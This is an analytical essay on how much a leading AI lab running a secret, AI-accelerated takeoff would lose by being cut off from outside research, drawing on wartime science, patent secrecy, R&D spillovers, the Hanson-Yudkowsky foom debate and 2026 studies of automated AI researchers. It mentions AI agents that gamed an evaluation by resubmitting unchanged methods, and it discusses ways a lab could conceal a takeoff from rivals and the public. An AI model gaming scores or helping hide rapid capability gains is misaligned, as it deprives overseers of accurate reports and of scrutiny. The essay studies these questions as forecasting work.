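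A leader that wanted to hide a takeoff would probably hire more slowly, because background checks could take months and many candidates would decline a job they could not discuss. It might also divide its staff into compartments, so that each person saw only part of the work. A new employee could then reach fewer colleagues, and someone who knew why a method had failed elsewhere might never meet the team about to try it. In Singh and Agrawal's results, roughly half of a recruit's contribution comes from other people using the recruit's ideas, and compartments would put that half at risk.

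What the leader would lose depends on how quickly hired knowledge ages. Suppose that in normal times new hires replace this knowledge as fast as it goes out of date, and that without them it loses half its value every h months. Then, t months after hiring stops:

share still useful = 2^(−t/h)

The earlier estimate of the outside share implied that private gains from outside, including those from hires, were about 4 to 6 per cent of the leader's research input. The table uses 5 per cent, and 20 per cent for a lab that relies much more on hires. It assumes that inside and outside research add together and that λ is 1, and shows how far behind the leader would be after a six-month stop, at the normal pace of research. The half-lives are guesses.

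| What hires mainly bring | Half-life | Still useful after six months | Delay if hires supply 5% of input | Delay if they supply 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement and craft | 3 years | 89% | half a day | 2 days |
| Methods in everyday use | 1 year | 71% | 1 day | 6 days |
| Rivals' newest methods | 3 months | 25% | 4 days | 17 days |

The delay is small if recruits mostly bring experience, because existing staff still have theirs. It is much larger if the leader relies on recruits to learn what its rivals have just discovered. In that case, a full year without recruits would delay the heavily dependent lab by about 48 days, nearly three times as long as six months without them would, because little of the old knowledge would still be useful in the second half of the year.

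These averages don't show the risk of one large loss. If a rival made a discovery as important as reasoning models during the six months and kept it secret, the leader could miss it entirely. Rivals make no discovery that large in most six-month periods, but a leader that cannot hire has no good way to tell when they have made one.

The takeoff would make most of what new hires know less useful, as it would most new open papers, because the leader would soon be far ahead. A recruit from a rival could still mention a neglected idea or an expensive failure, but would rarely bring a method the leader had not already surpassed. An end to hiring would hurt the leader more if a rival were taking off at about the same time, because the rival's private discoveries would then be valuable and would soon go out of date.

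The effect of a hiring freeze also depends on which lab is ahead. Anthropic gains far more people than it loses, and DeepMind is its largest known source of people with frontier experience, so a freeze would cut off useful hires. DeepMind has been losing some of its best-known researchers, so if the freeze also stopped departures, DeepMind might keep more talent than it gave up in new hires.

Keeping people would be easier to justify than hiring them. A leader could offer large payments to employees who stayed until a certain date, and outside California it could enforce non-competes. Fewer departures would stop rivals from learning its methods, or even that the takeoff had begun. This would protect the leader's advantage, but it would speed up the leader's own research only by preserving experience it would otherwise have to rebuild. Keeping staff could even slow the leader slightly in the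 long run, since rivals who learned less from former employees would publish fewer improvements for it to read.

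## What happened when other researchers were cut off from outside work

The estimated harm from a hiring freeze depends on guesses about how fast knowledge goes out of date. Economists have measured how much isolation harmed the work of university scientists and industrial inventors. They have also estimated how much companies and countries gain from other people's research in normal times.

### Scientists divided by the First World War

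War in 1914 split the world's leading scientists between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central powers, including Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists lost contact with Germany, whose researchers had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and after the war kept German and Austrian colleagues out of many international meetings until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break to estimate what scientists lose without recent foreign work.

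Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, which let researchers measure the delays later. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. American scientists could still read German papers, but very late, and they could no longer meet the people who wrote them.

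References in 35,126 papers show the same break. References to recent research from the other camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to references to home research, which Iaria and colleagues describe as a decline of about 85 per cent. That figure exaggerates the loss of contact, because replacing a foreign reference with a home one both lowers the foreign share and raises the home share. If the shares for home, friendly and enemy research add up to 100 per cent, the estimates imply that the enemy share fell by roughly half, from about 26 to 13 per cent. References to foreign work from before the war did not fall in this way. This suggests that scientists were still willing to credit an enemy and kept using the foreign ideas they already had, but had not seen the new papers.

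To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the other camp's best work before the war with fields that had relied on work from home. Among American biochemists' references to frontier research, 32 per cent were to the other camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the war in the same country, so a gap that opened between them after 1914 probably came from the lost research. In simplified form, the equation is:

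papers per year = scientist effect + year effect + b × (prewar reliance on the other camp) × (1 after 1914, otherwise 0) + other terms

The estimate of b implies that the biochemists published 33 per cent fewer papers a year than if they had relied on foreign work as little as the biologists did. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on the other camp, it implies a 55 per cent reduction compared with a field that used only home frontier research. Both figures are imprecise, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 9 to 57 per cent for the biochemists.

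The best research suffered most. In the fields that relied on foreign frontier work, a scientist's yearly chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination had been about one in a thousand. For a field like American biochemistry, the estimated fall was large enough to eliminate that chance, though the estimate rests on only 234 nominees. For the same amount of prewar reliance, losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers, by later citations, did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent. A lab could therefore miss most outside research and lose little, provided it still saw the few most important papers.

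The war could have reduced output in other ways. Iaria and colleagues controlled for fighting on a country's territory and for its war deaths, checked more than 6,500 obituaries, and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. The result held each time. But scientists who relied on foreign colleagues in their own camp also seem to have published less. Their drop was about half as large as that of scientists who relied on the opposing camp, and the difference could be due to chance. This weakens the case that losing access to foreign work reduced output, but doesn't rule it out, because some contact within each camp also broke down.

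The American biochemists' 32 per cent falls within the range of 20 to 60 per cent estimated earlier for a leading AI lab's outside share. If home and foreign research simply added together, and both fields had lost all enemy research, the biochemists would have fallen 28 per cent behind the biologists. The central estimate is slightly larger, even though they lost only part of the enemy research. This suggests that home and foreign research made each other more productive, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out simple addition.

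### Inventions kept secret in the Second World War

From July 1940 the United States Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. It issued about 11,200 such orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies how the orders affected later invention. Inventors under these orders could still read what others published, as a leading AI lab could if the only change it made was to stop publishing.

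A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead, because officials picked the more important inventions. Patents with secrecy orders later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. Gross therefore used the length of secrecy. An order on an application from 1940 could last five years, while one on an application from early 1945 lasted only months. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same technical class and filing year, then looked at how the difference changed over the course of the war:

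effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − ordinary, filed in 1945) − (secret − ordinary, filed in 1940)

Across all patents, he found no clear effect. Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Long secrecy reduced citations by other people but not owners' citations of their own inventions, so the owners seem to have kept building on their work as before, while their rivals lost the chance to do so.

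The contractors' patents showed no effect. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with approved people, especially military suppliers, so limited sharing may have been enough to keep follow-on work going. A leading lab could likewise try letting a few vetted outsiders work on its methods.

The loss was also temporary. Patents filed three or four years after a secret invention were less likely to cite it if it had stayed secret for longer, but the difference faded in later patents. Long secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions or prevented one generation of them, but not to have permanently stopped inventors from building on the original idea. AI research moves much faster than 1940s engineering did, so the delay would probably be shorter in AI.

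Patent examiners, not inventors, chose most of these citations, and the Patent Office only began to print them in 1947. The citations show that two inventions are related, but not that one inventor read about the other's work. Gross therefore also traced how new technical words from patent titles spread. Again, the longer an invention had been secret, the less its words spread in later patents. In a large collection of scanned books, words from secret patents became relatively more common only from 1945.

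Secrecy did harm some owners in another way. Companies with many secret inventions tended to stop patenting in the affected technical areas. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without a government research contract. One likely reason is that they couldn't sell their inventions. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, although terms from other new patents did. An AI lab that uses its own methods for research benefits from them without selling anything, so it would mostly avoid this harm.

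### What companies gain from one another's research

Another company's research normally affects a firm in two opposite ways. The firm may learn from it and become more productive, which is called a technology spillover, but it may also lose customers if the other company uses the research to make a better product. If the two companies compete using similar technology, their sales figures mix both effects.

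Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close each pair of American companies was in technology and, independently, in the markets where they sold. For technology, they compared the share of each company's patents in each of 426 technical classes. If T is a company's list of shares, then:

closeness of A and B = (T_A · T_B) / (|T_A| × |T_B|)

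The top of the fraction multiplies the two companies' patent shares in each class and adds up the results, and the bottom scales the total to between 0 and 1. If A has half its patents in radio and half in batteries, and B has half in radio and half in engines, their closeness is 0.5. A research stock of $10 billion at B then adds $5 billion to the pool A might learn from. The same formula, with shares of sales in each industry instead of patents, gives a pool of competing research. A company that is close to A in technology but sells in other markets can teach A something without taking its customers.

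A boom could also raise research and productivity at many companies together, even if none learned from the others. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. They concluded that technology spillovers outweigh the harm from competition, and that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it.

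*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 companies to 1,985. It estimated that a little more research returns 58 per cent to society and 14 per cent to the company doing it. An earlier working paper, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reports that the ratio of society's return to the company's had grown from about three to about four. Companies have become better at defending their intellectual property, but this does not seem to have stopped ideas from spreading.

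On these figures, about three quarters of the return on a company's research goes to others. This does not mean that three quarters of a company's progress comes from outside. Identical companies would each receive as much as they gave, but a technology leader probably gives more than it receives. Dyevre (2023) found that smaller companies gain more productivity from publicly funded research than larger ones do, which also suggests that a very large lab would lose proportionally less. None of the companies lost access to all outside research, so the estimates are of little use for predicting the effects of a complete break.

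Only technology spillovers matter for the pace of a takeoff. Losing customers to a rival would reduce the leader's revenue but would not directly slow its research on fixed hardware. The two effects would be hard to separate for frontier AI labs, because these labs use similar technology and sell similar products.

Publicly funded research may matter most over long periods. Dyevre fitted a growth model to American data and attributed about a third of the fall in productivity growth between 1950 and 2017 to a decline in such research, a large effect but one that took decades to build up.

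### Large and small research countries

Countries differ greatly in how much they depend on foreign ideas, and size is one of the main reasons. *International Technology Diffusion* (Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, 1999) used data on productivity, numbers of researchers and foreign patents to estimate how ideas moved between the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Inventors normally pay for a foreign patent only where others are likely to use the idea.

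Their estimates imply that research abroad was about two thirds as powerful as research at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two thirds of the growth in each of the five countries. The United States got roughly two fifths of its productivity growth from foreign research, while Germany, France and Britain each got more than four fifths. Wolfgang Keller's 2004 survey, also called *International Technology Diffusion*, concluded that foreign technology accounts for 90 per cent or more of productivity growth in most countries.

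A leading AI lab is more like the United States than like a small country if it does a large part of the useful research in its field. Two fifths happens to match the middle estimate of the lab's outside share, but the match means little, because a whole economy's productivity also depends on things like imported machines. The effect of relative size carries over better to AI labs. A small country's researchers cannot work on everything, so most good ideas come from elsewhere. As the leader's automated workforce grew, the lab would become larger relative to the rest of its field, and its dependence on outside research should fall.

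Size protects a lab less if it is strong overall but weak in one area. The United States was already a major scientific power in 1914, but its biochemists depended on Germany. A leading lab could likewise be ahead in reinforcement learning but depend on outsiders for better chip software.

### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used that term for a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows, so doing its own research gives a company new ideas and also makes it better at using other people's.

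The study combined spending figures from 1,719 business units of American companies with a survey of research managers about where their industries got useful knowledge. Suppliers often provide knowledge that is ready to use, whereas university findings need more work. Companies spent more on their own research where the useful outside knowledge took more work to use. This suggests that managers treated their own research as a way to learn from others, although the study did not measure how much companies learned.

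If a lab's own research and outside research make each other more valuable in this way, the best lab has the most to lose from isolation. The wartime data give this some support. After 1914, the output of scientists with above-median productivity fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the others, and Iaria and colleagues interpret this as a sign that good scientists make more use of frontier work. But those are absolute declines, and productive scientists had more papers to lose. If they wrote ten times as much as the others and their output fell ten times as much, both groups lost the same percentage.

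Automation could greatly increase a lab's ability to use outside research. Iaria and colleagues point out that the main difficulty is now finding the important papers among millions, rather than getting hold of them. Automated researchers could read them all, so the leading lab might gain more from the same outside literature than it did before, at least early in a takeoff, before its own methods pulled far ahead.

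### How far the comparison with an AI lab holds

The First World War is a poor match for a lab that works in secret but can still download papers. American scientists lost timely journals and personal contact together, so the data can't separate the effects of the two losses. A leader that stopped sending staff to conferences would lose only the personal contact. It would be more like the owners of secret patents, whose citations of their own work did not fall. The wartime losses become more relevant if rivals also stop publishing, or if the leader moves to an isolated site and strictly limits what comes in.

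The historical breaks also lasted for years. The output of scientists who had relied on the other camp fell sharply after 1914 and had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. But yearly counts of papers cannot show what happened in the first few months, and some papers published in 1915 would have reported work done before the war. A takeoff might be over before a comparable loss appeared.

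However, AI research moves quickly. Iaria and colleagues count work from the previous five years as recent, while an AI training method can go from a first experiment to a frontier model in nine months. DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers is much shorter than the 500-day delay at Harvard in 1917, but it may keep readers just as far behind the frontier.

The main limit of this comparison is that German and American scientists both worked at human speed, so important work accumulated about as fast on the other side as at home. A leader running at eight times the normal pace, as in the earlier example, would miss much less relative to its own progress than the American biochemists did, even if it saw no new outside work. It could still miss something important, since the wartime losses came mainly from a very small number of papers.

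## Whether the leader could replace outside ideas with its own

If a leading AI lab lost access to outside research, its own researchers, human or automated, would find some of the missing ideas later. The longer that took, the more isolation would set the lab back.

### Where an idea came from and when the lab would have had it

The outside share, s, is based on who had each idea first, so it doesn't show how much the leader needed someone else to have it. A better measure of a lab's dependence on an outside idea is the delay between when the idea reaches the lab from outside and when the lab would have found it alone.

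A lab that gets a smaller share of its ideas from outside can still be far more dependent on them, if it would take much longer to find them itself. Suppose a lab adopts ten equally useful ideas a year, five of them from outside, and then the outside supply stops. If the lab finds each missing idea itself three weeks later than it would have arrived, it is always missing the last three weeks of outside ideas, which is about 0.3 of an idea, or a week and a half of normal progress. If another lab takes only two of its ten ideas from outside but needs two extra years to find each of them, then after two years it is missing four ideas and is nearly five months behind.

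If d is the delay for each idea, and inside and outside ideas simply add together, then:

time lost after t months = s × (t or d, whichever is smaller)

If the takeoff is shorter than d, the lab finds none of the missing ideas in time and loses the whole outside share. The formula understates the lab's loss in one way, because it leaves out the time that staff take from new ideas to look for missing ones.

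Crediting a lab with an idea can also make the lab look more independent than it is. Moonshot itself worked out how to keep the Muon optimiser stable in a very large model, but Muon came from a hobbyists' contest.

Nobody has measured d for a frontier lab. People who disagree about whether an isolated project could advance faster than the rest of the world mostly disagree, in effect, about how large d is.

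### Many small ideas or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in one AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes his definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours.

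Hanson began by imagining UberTool, a company that uses its own tools to make better tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart meant these tools to help his team build better ones, but the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that, besides a few key insights, tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

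Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions each fission sets off, and a chain reaction grows if k is above 1. He thought using computers to design computers did not bring k above 1, and would not have even if Engelbart had made his own chips and electricity. An AI that rewrites itself would have a much stronger loop, because it improves the system that does the research. That explains why an AI project might keep accelerating where Engelbart's did not, but not where the small insights would come from.

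Hanson wrote again in 2011 that, according to research on innovation, "most value comes from many small innovations". Large ones are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Yudkowsky put more weight on insight into how intelligence works. Hanson granted that insight can be powerful, but replied that some systems are a mass of details and "to master such systems you must master those details".

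The record of AI since then partly supports each of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any academic field. Compute savings look much lumpier, since two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, made up 88 per cent of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. But better training data comes from many small decisions about what to keep or discard, and some researchers think data explains most of the progress.

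If Hanson is right that most useful ideas are small, the leader might replace them more easily than he supposed. Automated researchers can look for large numbers of small improvements, and a lab can test many of them quickly. His stronger point may be that innovations come from diverse users as well as builders. A lab that stops releasing its models has far fewer users to show it what goes wrong.

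### Whether improvements spread between projects

Hanson compared the arrival of AI with three earlier jumps in the world's growth: the first humans, farming and industry. He thought all three came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that each spread its gains more equally than the one before. On that view, a project that cuts itself off gives up the sharing that made past growth fast.

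Yudkowsky replied that AI projects would have little to share. In 2008 each project used its own architecture, so an improvement to one program rarely worked in another. If that was still true when a takeoff began, he wrote, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread". The leader would then keep its lead without much secrecy and miss little by ignoring other projects.

Hanson expected the designs to converge. He argued that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and settle on a few, and that commercial developers work harder at compatibility than academic visionaries do. He added that loners "who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups" that share improvements.

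He was closer to the truth about the years since. Most leading labs now build on the Transformer, so developers could adopt FlashAttention and Muon from one another with modest changes. Through distillation, models are even trained on each other's answers, a kind of trade between AI systems that Yudkowsky thought would be very difficult. Isolation therefore hurts a lab more than it would have in the world Yudkowsky described, because the lab loses outside ideas that would have worked in its own models.

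Yudkowsky could still be right later in a takeoff. If the leader's automated researchers moved to a design that nobody else used, outside work on Transformers would gradually stop being useful to them. The leader would then depend less on outsiders, but it would first have to find the new design on its own.

### Whether one project can outrun the rest

Years before the debate, Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) grouped a "local singularity" with self-sufficient space colonies as visions of a future in which one part of the world depends unusually little on the rest. He objected that people became rich through the worldwide division of labour. A local takeoff requires that overall progress in some field depend only on advances within that field, and that a small group be able to produce those advances at will.

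Yudkowsky accepted part of this. "Your cascades can only go through what you do locally," he wrote about UberTool, since a company can't use its secret tools to improve the chips and electricity it buys. He also imagined research teams of simulated human minds that run ten thousand times as fast as people. If one team finds a way to think 50 per cent faster and keeps that lead for fifty minutes, it gains about half a year of extra thinking time, which it can use to find the next improvement. But he allowed that if most of each team's research comes from trading with other teams, "a 50% advantage for a local group doesn't cascade much".

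For example, if half of a lab's research input comes from outside and the inside and outside contributions add together, speeding up the lab's own half by 50 per cent raises the total by only 25 per cent. The outside share therefore matters on Yudkowsky's account too, at least at the start. He expected that share to fall as AI systems took over more of the steps that a project used to leave to others.

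Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a similar idea called the crossover, the point when a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. Bostrom thought a takeoff was more likely to last anywhere from minutes to a few years than to last decades, and he expected one project to pull ahead of all others unless the projects had collaborated closely beforehand. Hanson objected that the rest of the world is also innovating as hard as it can, and that better software would speed up outsiders nearly as much as the project itself. His objection is good if outsiders have similar AI, but it is much weaker in a secret takeoff, where the leader keeps the AI that does the research to itself.

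Hanson also had in mind a much smaller project than a frontier lab in 2026. He was arguing against the idea that, in his words, a "small project machine in a basement" could take over the world within days. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the debate book, Hanson put the chance that a hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. By the earlier estimate, a frontier lab already supplies 40 to 80 per cent of its own useful research. Even at the low end, an eightfold speed-up would make its own research about five times as large as everything it got from outside.

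Hanson's scepticism about the basement is therefore weak evidence about whether such a lab could keep going alone. His argument about variety still applies, because eight times as much research from one place may not include the ideas that other places would have had.

### Rediscovery after someone else has succeeded

The best-known cases of one AI lab reproducing another's work suggest that d can be short. Several other labs had reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only about a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

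The most striking case is the rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to get a method like that of OpenAI's o1 working. Epoch AI finds the rumour believable, but adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the two weeks don't measure how far behind Anthropic was. Getting a method to work is also only the first step, and Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out more than five months after OpenAI announced o1.

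RoseTTAFold, the academic copy of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, is better documented. Its makers knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure directly from sets of related sequences, that it used attention, and that one part handled rotations of the protein consistently. Epoch AI notes that they did not know the detailed architecture, the formulas for scoring errors in training, or DeepMind's other training methods. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. By then the academics had replaced all the missing details with their own in about seven months and trained their model for four weeks on 64 chips, though it was less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

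In both cases, the people who followed knew that the method worked and roughly what it looked like. That knowledge saves a lot of searching. Suppose a lab has twenty plausible directions and tests them one at a time in random order. On average it reaches the right one on the tenth or eleventh try, whereas a lab that has heard a rival's announcement can go straight to it. At that ratio, two weeks with a hint would correspond to about five months without one, and seven months to about six years. The number twenty is invented, and a lab with enough chips could test several directions at once. But delays measured after an announcement are a poor guide to how long a lab would take with no hint.

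Some ideas have taken much longer to find. OpenAI published its mistaken advice on model size in 2020, and DeepMind published a correction two years later. The Adam optimiser came out in 2014. Muon, which was later shown to match it with about half the compute, came out in late 2024. A shortage of chips can't explain that ten-year gap, because Muon's inventors used very small models. Closed labs may have known about either improvement earlier and not published it. These cases are also memorable partly because the delays were long, so a typical idea probably takes less time to find.

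A leader that could still read the news would get a hint about what works whenever a rival announced a success. It would get no such hints if its rivals kept their successes secret or if it ignored outside work. Once it was well ahead, nobody else could tell it which methods beyond the frontier were worth trying.

### Ideas from automated researchers in 2026

In a takeoff, AI systems would do most of the searching for ideas, so their ability to produce useful ones matters more than the human staff's. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested this ability, with very different results.

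Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the narrow task of devising training methods to stop small language models from behaving badly in one of ten ways, such as deceiving users or going along with a user's false beliefs. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a model with each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. The agents could not train the model on answers from a stronger one.

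For each benchmark, the score was the part of the remaining gap that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which drops to zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. A separate check excluded methods that damaged the model's general ability.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, which they carried out faithfully. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check. In the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human method.

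Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. But the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In 30 further runs, the agents began with a human researcher's idea, and they did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. The experiment shows that they didn't need a person to choose among known ideas, but it didn't test what they could do without other people's ideas. All the agents read the same published literature before starting, searched the web again before each proposal, and had to cite at least five references for each method.

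A leader that relied only on its own research would still be in a fairly good position, because it would keep everything already published and could go on combining old methods for some time. Researchers could measure its dependence on outside ideas directly by training a model only on text from before a certain date and timing how long copies of the model take to work out what people published afterwards.

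Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to such a test. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full web access. The original papers' authors then reviewed its work. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

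The agents failed despite having the right starting idea. They proposed directions that closely resembled the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

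This suggests that a leader working alone could face a kind of delay that the rediscovery cases don't show. A lab can have an idea at the start, test it badly, and abandon it for years. An outside paper showing that the idea works when done properly would correct the mistake.

The study is small. The authors knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the work, so the agents' failure shows only that they needed more than six days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. A software-only takeoff, by definition, begins with AI that can do every research task, so the leader's systems would have to judge their own results better than these agents did.

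The two studies are consistent if feedback matters most. Chen's agents got a reliable score soon after each attempt, while the other agents had to decide what counted as a good answer. Much work on training efficiency resembles the first task, since a lab can measure how well a model predicts text. Choosing which new direction deserves a year of work is more like the second.

### Whether many copies give many points of view

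Outside research comes from many groups that differ in training, taste, equipment and funding. Each may be unlikely to try a particular odd idea, but together they cover a lot of ground. If 100 independent groups each have a 2 per cent chance of trying an idea this year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98^100 = 87 per cent

If the leader has 100 copies of one AI that all make the same judgement, the chance stays at 2 per cent, but it rises to about 10 per cent if the copies vary as much as five independent groups would. Real copies vary because chance affects their answers and a lab can give them different instructions, but it is unclear how many independent groups that variation would match.

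Chen and colleagues sorted every method their agents proposed into families and tracked how evenly the proposals were spread among them. The spread became only slightly less even while the scores kept rising. The agents did not get better results on problems where they explored more widely. This suggests that a lab can make steady progress on a well-defined task without much variety in its methods.

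It is weaker evidence about research in general. Another copy of Claude had drawn up the list of families from published work, so the measure could easily miss a new kind of method. The agents also saw one another's results and built on the leading ones, which would tend to make their approaches more similar. A lab could reduce this by keeping teams apart, but the teams would then repeat more of each other's work.

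Differences between models may also help less than one would hope. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, nearly all the same failings appeared. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models' weaknesses may overlap. The weaknesses of a single lab's models would probably overlap even more.

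Shared weaknesses matter most when answers are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on AI safety could look convincing while containing serious errors that both the agents and their human supervisors miss. In Chen's experiment, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 approved each method's code, so it could have missed the same errors as the agents it checked. Chen and colleagues did catch cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

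In work on training efficiency, a bad method is often easy to detect because the model predicts text less well. But a lab can miss errors in assumptions it no longer tests. OpenAI's models improved year after year while it followed its rule on model size, and another lab's experiments were needed to show publicly that they could have been much better. An isolated leader would have to assign some of its own researchers to question what the rest of the lab takes for granted.

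Greater variety also takes chips. Chen's 150 or so attempts on each problem used only about 75 chip-hours of training, because the models were small. In a separate run, twelve agents spent a week improving a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. Ideas about pretraining need tests at even larger scales, and the lab in the earlier example could run the full set of tests on at most about 35 of them. A leader could therefore generate thousands of unusual ideas and try them in small models, where Muon began. It would have much more trouble replacing ideas that can be shown to work only in large models, because rivals now run many of those tests on their own chips.

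## How much slower one lab would progress than a pooled-world model predicts

A pooled-world model overestimates how fast a secretive leader would progress, because it also applies the AI speedup to outside researchers, who do not have the leader's AI. The size of the error depends on the outside share, s, and on how well the leader's own research can replace outside research. The figures below are original calculations, and most of their inputs are rough.

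Suppose that before the takeoff the leader's useful research input is 1, with 0.4 coming from outside and 0.6 from the leader itself, which puts s in the middle of the earlier range for a leading lab. AI then makes the leader's own research ten times faster, so a is 10, a little above Forethought's median of 8. Outside research continues at its old pace. Hardware stays fixed, and λ is 1, so progress speeds up in proportion to research input. For now, both research speeds also stay constant, so ideas do not get harder to find and better AI brings no further boost.

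### When own and outside research add

In a pooled model all research runs ten times as fast, and so does progress. If the leader speeds up alone, and its own research simply adds to what it gets from outside, then:

speed = a × (1 − s) + s = 10 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 6.4

If outside research stops reaching the leader, the final s disappears and the speed is 6.0. The pooled model therefore overestimates the speed by 4. Outsiders not speeding up, because the leader keeps its AI to itself, accounts for 3.6 of this, and the loss of their research accounts for only 0.4.

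How the gap splits between the two causes depends on a. The whole gap is a × s, and the cut-off accounts for s of it, or a fraction 1/a. If AI doubles the speed of the leader's own research, the pooled speed is 2, the single-lab speed is 1.6, and a cut-off lowers it to 1.2, so each cause accounts for half the gap. If a is 1.5, a completely isolated leader would progress at 0.9 times its old pace, slower than if it had stayed open and used no AI. An isolated leader beats its old pace only once a exceeds 1/(1 − s), which is about 1.7 here. A lab that cuts itself off while its AI is still a modest help therefore loses a much larger share of its speed than one that waits.

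### When each kind of research needs the other

Addition assumes that enough inside research can replace any amount of outside research. If the leader needs both, multiplying them is a better description:

research input = own research^(1 − s) × outside research^s

If outside research stays unchanged, the leader's speed is a^(1 − s) = 10^0.6, or about 4.0. Slow outsiders now hold the leader back much more, because each doubling of its own research raises the total by only 52 per cent.

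The table converts these speeds into the months the leader would need for five years' worth of progress at its old pace.

| Outside share (s) | Pooled model | Add, outside work still arrives | Add, outside work cut off | Multiply, outside work still arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9.4 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 30 |

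A lab that gets only a tenth of its useful research from outside would progress almost as fast as the pooled model predicts. A lab that gets 70 per cent from outside would take about three to five times as long as the model predicts. Even the slowest case in the table is twice as fast as normal progress, so a pooled model can be badly wrong about the date of a takeoff and still right that one is under way.

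### What happens at a total cut-off

The table omits multiplication with outside work cut off because the formula then gives an absurd result. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the leader's progress would stop completely, however many automated researchers it had. The American biochemists who lost access to German research in 1914 continued to publish, though less than before.

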